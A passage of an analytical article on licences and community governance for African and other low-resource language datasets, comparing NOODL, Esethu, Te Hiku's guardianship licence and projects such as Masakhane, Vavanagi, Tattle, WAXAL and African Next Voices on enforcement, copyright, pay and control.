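| Berlin university doing research | Benefit before use | Free |

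Esethu gives a more sensible result than NOODL for the Chinese company and for the university, whose researchers may have no money to share. It is harder on a small company in Bolivia or Nepal, which would pay a fee under Esethu but not under NOODL.

The two licences also handle money differently. NOODL lets each provider decide what the benefit should be. Esethu's commercial agreement requires all proceeds to fund more datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages. Speakers of those languages gain through paid recording work and better technology, but they cannot vote to spend the money on something else, such as a school. Those who make recordings also assign them irrevocably to the dataset's creators, although they keep their moral rights and can ask for limits or corrections under South African privacy law.

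### The isiXhosa dataset and its projected growth

To test the framework, the team made the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset, or ViXSD. Four men and four women recorded 10 hours of speech by reading aloud articles from a South African government magazine. The speakers received a fair market rate. Way With Words, a transcription company, manages the commercial licences.

Even this small set of recordings was useful. The team trained Meta's MMS, a speech model that covers more than 1,000 languages, further on ViXSD, and its word error rate on isiXhosa fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people reading the same magazine, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary conversation.

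The framework's main aim is to keep funding new recordings from licence fees. *The Esethu Framework* projects that the dataset will grow from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months, with up to four full-time transcribers. It assumes that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and rises by 20% each quarter. Read literally, these assumptions would fund far less growth. At the original cost per hour, the first month's revenue would pay for a tenth of an hour, and the whole year's revenue for about 1.6 hours. The team would need vastly more customers or much cheaper recording to reach 893 hours, and it doesn't report receiving any fees.

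### Who would catch a company that ignored the terms?

Suppose the Berlin start-up downloads DhoNam, trains its recogniser and never contacts Maseno. No one can enforce the licence until someone notices, and a recogniser that understands Dholuo is weak evidence, since the start-up could have trained it on other data. A platform's records might show that an employee downloaded the files, but not what happened to them afterwards. Okorie and Omino admit that providers may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take action against them.

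If Maseno did find out, it would need a legal right to enforce. Omino says whoever makes a recording owns the copyright in it. For DhoNam, people recorded themselves on their phones, but many countries give the copyright to whoever arranged the recording, which would probably be the project. A speaker who felt cheated would therefore have to either persuade the project to sue or rely on data protection law.

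Copyright covers the recordings but not the Dholuo words, sounds and grammar in them. Maseno could therefore bring a claim only over the start-up's copying of the recordings, which the law may permit. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy material they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable, so a condition that appears only in the text of a licence might not be enough. Research organisations have a stronger exception, which a contract cannot override. A university in Berlin might therefore be entitled to train on DhoNam for research even if it gives no benefit.

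The place of training matters too, because copyright differs from country to country. If the start-up trained its model on servers in the United States, the case could depend on fair use, a flexible exception that American judges have applied to some AI training but not all. Maseno would have to pay lawyers in a foreign country to bring a case over a dataset of 51 hours of speech, and the start-up might respond by paying only what it already owed. Under NOODL, a user who corrects a violation within 30 days gets the licence back. Unless the provider could also win damages, a company would lose little by waiting to see whether anyone noticed the violation.

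A provider can also base a claim on terms that a user accepts before downloading. A contract can bind the user even where copyright doesn't cover the data, and the DhoNam page is written as a list of things the user agrees to. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, so if an employee passed the files to another company, Maseno would have no contract with that company. Okorie and Omino suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers who use other people's data. Each provider would then not have to bring its own case.

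The licence is more likely to influence companies that want a good reputation or whose customers ask where their training data came from. These companies are also the most likely to avoid unfamiliar terms, which is easy with Dholuo because they can use other data. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0 on the same platform as DhoNam, though volunteers had validated only 30 of those hours. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* also lists Dholuo among the languages in its open collection. Maseno can still offer companies more voices and recordings on particular topics, such as farming and health care, but it cannot charge much for data with free substitutes.

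### Two datasets and no recorded payment

NOODL covered at least two datasets by April 2026, although Tarkowski wrote that month that it applied only to DhoNam. In *Mafoko* ("words" in Setswana), Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) had already released a collection of specialist vocabulary under the licence. The team gathered term lists from South African government departments and universities, often published as PDFs that computers could not easily read, and turned them into 25,189 standardised entries covering subjects such as health, law and mathematics.

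Marivate and colleagues read NOODL as giving African researchers open access and requiring outside companies to negotiate before using the data commercially. They don't mention a ban on selling to African customers. They had to leave one source, a glossary of 100 robotics terms, under its original Creative Commons licence because that licence was incompatible with NOODL.

Copyright is a weaker basis for Mafoko's terms than for DhoNam's. A single pair of words, such as the English and Tshivenda terms for "register", is unlikely to qualify for copyright in most countries, although the selection and arrangement of a whole list might. The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but that right generally protects only makers based in the EU. The team put Mafoko on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, where its intended users can easily find it but a company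 can also easily copy it without negotiating.

Adoption has hardly spread beyond the people who developed the licence. Marivate helped create NOODL and is also one of the researchers behind Esethu. CIPIT's project page names Maseno as the first community to put NOODL into practice and lists no others. Neither that page nor Tarkowski's report mentions any benefit that a user in a high-income country has provided. DhoNam had been available for less than a year by the start of December 2026, which is not long for a company to find a dataset, negotiate and deliver something. Still, the licence has not yet been shown to secure benefits from such users, which is what distinguishes it from an ordinary open licence.

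Many dataset makers have a more basic problem. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, a student project by Gordon and Madekufamba at the University of Pretoria, examined 249 African language projects and found that most datasets lacked clear copyright and licensing information. A provider who hasn't stated any terms has little basis for complaining about how a company uses the data.

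### Does such a licence enclose a commons?

Supporters of open data have objected that NOODL restricts a resource everyone could share. NOODL discriminates between groups of users, which widely used definitions of openness forbid. After Omino's 2025 talk, the moderator wondered whether a licence could treat users differently according to geography. Omino answered, "I'd like to hear why you can't." She said the aim was to make the playing field fair. In her view, a language belongs to the community that preserved it, so the community should get something back when a company makes money from it.

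Tarkowski also rejects the objection, since NOODL lets everyone use the data and adds conditions only for some. He compares it with the Affero General Public License, which programmers wrote after companies avoided sharing their improvements to free software by running it on their own servers. Older licences required sharing only when a company distributed the program. People who believe in sharing have therefore tightened their licences before, but the comparison doesn't justify unequal terms, because the Affero licence applies the same conditions to students and multinationals.

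Without a licence that favours them, communities may not share their data at all. *The Esethu Framework* cites a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a language spoken in Namibia, with English translations. The team did not release the sentences because it could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. If NOODL had existed, the team might have given outsiders access to the data.

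That argument also works for DhoNam, because the recordings were new and nobody lost access to anything. It is weaker for Mafoko, because South African public bodies paid for many of the term lists, and a German charity that wants the machine-readable version now has to offer something in return. The charity can still go back to the original PDFs, as the Mafoko team did, so in practice the condition applies to the team's work of extracting and cleaning the lists.

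Not all Africans working in the field draw the same conclusion from shared ownership as Omino. Elikplim Sabblah, an adviser to a German-funded AI programme in Ghana, told the IGF panel that proverbs and stories belong to the whole community, and that data and models should therefore be open to everyone. Sabblah also recommended trying alternatives such as NOODL, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Omino sits on the board of Creative Commons, which has discussed both new licences with researchers.

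The conditions can also hinder African developers. Suppose a team in Kampala wants to blend DhoNam with the East African recordings that Masakhane released under CC BY-SA. NOODL's share-alike clause requires the blended version to carry NOODL or a compatible licence, while CC BY-SA requires CC BY-SA or one of the few licences that Creative Commons has approved as compatible, which do not include NOODL. The team could distribute the two collections side by side, each under its own terms, but it could not publish a single adapted dataset without special permission. Okorie and Omino accept that adding another licence makes such confusion worse, and call for tools that show developers which licences they can combine.

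## What do projects run by the communities do differently?

A licence such as NOODL governs data already collected, after the collector has picked the languages, written the questions and set the pay. In some projects, people from the source community make those decisions, though "community-based" can mean anything from a single consultation to full control. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) sorts projects on a five-level scale by who started them, who designed them, who runs them from day to day and who controls the data. At level 1, outsiders consult the community and do the rest themselves. At level 3, local people run a project that outsiders designed, and at level 5 the community does all four.

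### How Masakhane turned speakers into researchers

The translation network Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African machine learning meeting. The year before, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language technology conferences were African, according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020).

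Community-run projects trace bad translation software partly to missing contributors. For English and French, writers produce text, translators translate it, curators select it, engineers train a model on it, and evaluators who read both languages tell the engineers what went wrong. For a language such as Fon, spoken in Benin, some of these people are missing or have never met, and an engineer who can't read the output has to trust an automatic score.

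Masakhane set no entry requirements and had no fixed roles. Someone who joined wanting school materials in their own language could follow a tutorial, train a small model on Google's Colab computing service and become a junior engineer. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agenda and posted notes for anyone who missed the call. Researchers from outside Africa could join too, and some became mentors.

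The paper has nearly 50 named authors, including people at South Africa's parliament and a Nigerian college of dental technology. The first author is the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stands for the whole community. *Masakhane* (2020), an earlier paper, also puts ∀ first and lists everyone else in random order, to protest the status that authors get from their position in the list.

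Within a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with a test score, mostly for translating from English into 39 African languages. The contributors chose the languages they cared about, but most of the training text came from JW300, the religious collection whose owner later withdrew it. Some members began making better material. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

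Eleven members also volunteered as evaluators. In ten days they corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages, often with help from family and friends. Their corrections revealed a weakness in the Igbo model that the automatic scores had not shown. The Yoruba and Igbo models had each trained on about 415,000 sentence pairs, and on text from JW300 they scored 38.6 and 34.9 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. On a COVID-19 survey, scored against the evaluators' corrections, Yoruba got 85.9 and Igbo 11.9. Igbo has many dialects, and the model mixed them while the evaluator had to choose one. The exact scores mean little, because the survey had only 39 sentences and two evaluators who both corrected the Hausa translations agreed only modestly, but the gap between Yoruba and Igbo is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

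*The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) reports that Masakhane had more than 3,000 members on the messaging service Slack by 2025, though this figure doesn't show how many were active. The paper also lists MasakhaNER, a dataset in ten languages for teaching programs to pick out names in text. On its website, Masakhane offers to put outsiders in touch with translators but adds that "we do not support shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators".

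### Te Hiku Media and guardianship

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It wanted software that could transcribe its archive of Māori radio recordings. In 2018 it asked the public to read sentences aloud on a website, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, and later a tool that helps learners with pronunciation.

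Te Hiku looks after the recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence on behalf of the people they came from, without claiming to own them. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. The recordings are not open for anyone to download. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and the guardians decide whether the project would benefit Māori. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) groups the licence with NOODL and Esethu as attempts to deter extraction. Anyone can copy a NOODL dataset and ignore the terms, but Te Hiku gives its files only to applicants it has approved. The guardians can also judge a request on its merits instead of by the applicant's country.

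This control has drawbacks. Somebody has to read every request, and outsiders cannot check the data for errors as Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers did. Te Hiku still cannot keep the language itself out of other people's models, since OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser partly on Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku also had the support of a rich state, which granted it NZ$13 million over seven years in 2019. Few language groups in Africa or Papua New Guinea could expect such a grant from their governments.

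### A WhatsApp group in Papua New Guinea

The Hula language has about 10,000 speakers. Members of a Hula-language WhatsApp group were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build Vavanagi, a site where people translate English sentences into Hula. The group's members became the translators, and its administrators became the reviewers. Olewale and colleagues rate their own project at level 5 of a scale they devised, but the account of how it started supports that rating.

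The money also comes from the community. Hula people in the cities, who often have more cash and speak the language less, give 10 to 100 kina each to a fund that rewards translators in the village. The fund pays 0.10 kina a sentence, or between two and three US cents. At that rate, all 12,124 sentence pairs collected so far would have cost 1,212 kina, an average of about 16 kina for each of the 77 translators. This is closer to a token of thanks than a wage. Translators nonetheless finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a second batch of 1,500 in three days, and reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt.

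### Paying people as experts in India

Tattle is an Indian organisation that builds datasets for detecting online abuse. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied it for eight months in 2024, while the lead author helped it work out how to pay contributors and govern the data. One of the two datasets lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The other was to contain 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. ML Commons, an AI engineering consortium, paid for the second as a pilot.

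Tattle recruited 23 people for the prompts, including social workers, journalists and psychologists who had experienced such abuse or worked with its victims. It held six 90-minute workshops, kept the material closed between sessions to limit distress, and offered counselling. Contributors could also change the categories. Those working on the slur list pointed out that some sexual insults also demean sex work as a job, and proposed "profession" as a new label.

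Tattle paid everyone on the prompts project 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate. It shared out leftover money at another 932 rupees per workshop, so someone who attended all six received 16,392 rupees. Still, one past contributor declined to join because the pay was too low. Tattle also learned that funders found its approach expensive and were unlikely to pay for it on a larger scale.

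Tattle had less success in sharing control. It wanted contributors to help decide whether social media companies could use the slur list, and on what terms. Most of them thought Tattle should decide. Some had faced physical violence and considered online abuse a lesser problem. Several would have given the platforms the data for free if it protected even a few people, and one said that not engaging with big companies "is not an option". But one contributor challenged the licence and asked for more independence. Tattle has not settled how to govern the data, and its experience suggests that a community may not want to govern a dataset even when offered the chance.

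### Google's WAXAL and African Next Voices

WAXAL, the Google-backed speech collection, has a better claim to local control than most corporate datasets because its African partners own the data. But those partners are universities, companies and other organisations, not the speakers, and they agreed to open release under CC BY 4.0. Diack and colleagues write that the expert transcribers earned well above the local hourly average, but their discussion of pay does not include what the 5,021 speakers received.

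African Next Voices is a larger project led by African universities. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa when the project released its data that September. Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*, a blog post by one of the project's partners, cites a newer count of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages. The project's leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), explain that the money came mainly from the Gates Foundation, with some from Meta. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates grant at $2.2 million.

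*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of pay. The Kenyan team paid speakers 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour of recordings that passed review. At that rate, the speakers together earned about 6 million shillings ($46,000) for 3,005 hours. Transcribers got 5,000 shillings an hour.

An hour of approved speech takes more than an hour to record. In pilot trials, people read about 350 sentences in an hour of raw audio, but an hour of approved speech required 800 to 1,000 sentences. If that ratio held, someone reading aloud had to record for 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn the 2,000 shillings, or 700 to 875 shillings per hour of recording. The team says all its rates were above Kenya's minimum wage. Most of the recordings were unscripted, for which the ratio may differ.

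*Swivuriso*, the South African paper, says that pay varied by language but gives no amounts. Both teams released their data under CC BY 4.0, although the Kenyan team asks users to fill in a request form first. Neither paper names an owner for the data. Both teams also try to forbid some uses, such as surveillance for the Kenyan data and voice cloning for the South African data. But the licence allows reuse for any purpose and, as *Swivuriso* points out, bars extra legal restrictions, so these bans may have little more force than requests.

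| Project | Control of the data | Licence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vavanagi | Hula community | None described | 0.10 kina a sentence |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | Tattle, for now | Terms disputed | 1,200 rupees an hour, plus a bonus |
| WAXAL | African partner organisations own it | CC BY 4.0 | Speakers' pay not reported |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | No owner named | CC BY 4.0, with request form | 2,000 shillings per approved hour |
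| African Next Voices, South Africa | No owner named | CC BY 4.0 | Varied by language, amounts not reported |

Some of the people behind these open releases also helped to create NOODL or worked on data released under it. Okorie and Marivate are authors of *Swivuriso*, and Wanzare led both the Kenyan collection and DhoNam. The best-known advocates of licences that favour communities did not use one for their largest dataset. The South African team says that it wanted openness but that its choice also "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses". It does not say whether the funders insisted on CC BY.

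### Inclusion without power

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, argue that AI work can include more people without changing who profits or makes decisions. Workers at the labelling company Samasource earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Foreign research offices had not changed much either. Of 62 AI labs run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 68% were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it, and only four of the labs were in Africa. Chan and colleagues, who were all at North American institutions, want people in poorer countries to build models and run organisations. They also want governments to support domestic AI industries, much as South Korea once protected its manufacturers.

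By that standard, WAXAL is a partial improvement. African institutions ran the collection, own the results and can build on them. But the paper's first twelve authors all work at Google Research, and Google has the computers and products to make the most of the recordings. Meta is in a similar position with African Next Voices. It gave the project money, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the paper on Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, lists the project among its partners' data collection efforts.

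A project can also gain moral legitimacy merely because somebody took part in it, which Chan and colleagues, citing earlier work by Sloane and others, call "participation-washing". Google introduced WAXAL as "built by and for the community". The partners' role partly supports that description, but the speakers are only known to have consented and described pictures. One way to test such a slogan is to ask what the participants changed. At Masakhane they chose the languages and voted on the agenda, and at Tattle they rewrote the categories. The published account of WAXAL doesn't show that the speakers changed anything.

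The small projects also depend on outside companies and donors. Masakhane's beginners trained their models on a Google service, and Google Cloud gave a grant for larger models. Vavanagi organises on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and stores its data on Google's Firebase. It has spent less than $20 on technology, so it could move without losing much, but training and running a speech recogniser would cost more. When a community depends on a donor, the donor can decide that paying people properly is too expensive, as Tattle found.

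*An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) summarises a workshop at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba, which Nigatu helped to organise, where African researchers argued about this. Participants complained that talk of African "sovereignty" over AI is mostly about data, when computing, funding and economic returns matter as much. Some wanted heavy investment, pointing to the rapid progress of China and India, while others preferred slower growth led by communities. Panellists warned that the Asian programmes had harmed people and the environment. The workshop also heard a call for more African businesses to invest, so that less of the money comes from the West. Nigatu concludes that merely including African languages in a large data collection is "borderline theatrical". This is harsh on African Next Voices, which trained local teams and paid its speakers, but it is a fair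 objection to measuring inclusion by the number of languages.

### Who speaks for the speakers?

Even a level 5 project is run by particular people rather than the whole community. Vavanagi's reviewers are the administrators of a WhatsApp group, and Olewale and colleagues do not explain how the administrators got that position or what happens if other Hula speakers object to a use of the data. Elders who are uncomfortable writing Hula can send recordings, but translators still have to type. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but people from many other tribes also speak Māori.

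The large collections have the same difficulty on a different scale. The Kenyan team recruited speakers through respected local figures, which helped when people were wary of sharing their ID and phone numbers. But 64% of the contributors had been to college or university, few were known to be over 50, and the recording app failed on many cheap phones. The team also favoured the dialects used in formal media. Samburu, a variety of Maasai, made up 3% of the Maasai data. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings may work best for people whom institutions already reach easily, and a local team can produce that result as easily as a foreign one.

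Perhaps no procedure fully solves this. A vote of all Kikuyu speakers on a speech dataset would be absurd, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that people with urgent problems did not want to attend meetings about licences. Projects could meet a more modest standard by publishing who decides, how those people got the role and how a speaker can complain. None of these projects' papers covers all three.

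### What the projects have measured

The large collections have the best technical evidence. In *Swivuriso*, training on the new recordings cut Whisper's word error rate for Setswana from 223% to 13%. A rate can exceed 100% when a program inserts words that nobody said. For WAXAL, Diack and colleagues also had an AI model score how much of the meaning one retrained recogniser preserved, and the average score was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic scored 99 of the examples, and their ratings broadly agreed with the AI's. Other developers have begun to build on African Next Voices. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) presents recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, but describes them as suitable only for research and testing.

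Masakhane measured the quality of its translations and, less convincingly, the health of its community. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. The earlier paper mentions a survey of 37 people, so this was probably 32 of them.

Vavanagi and Tattle mainly report how they worked. Vavanagi's Hula team has counted sentences and asked eight translators how easy the site was to use, but it has not yet trained a model. The study of Tattle describes how contributors shaped the datasets, but not whether any chatbot or platform became safer for the women and minorities the datasets were meant to protect.

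None of these studies shows whether the speakers ended up better off. A lower error rate helps a Setswana-speaking farmer only if someone builds a service that she can afford and wants to use. The Kenyan team is unusually well placed to find out, because its request form records who asks for the data. A year later, the team could ask each user what they built and whether anyone in Kenya uses it, and publish the answers alongside the recordings.
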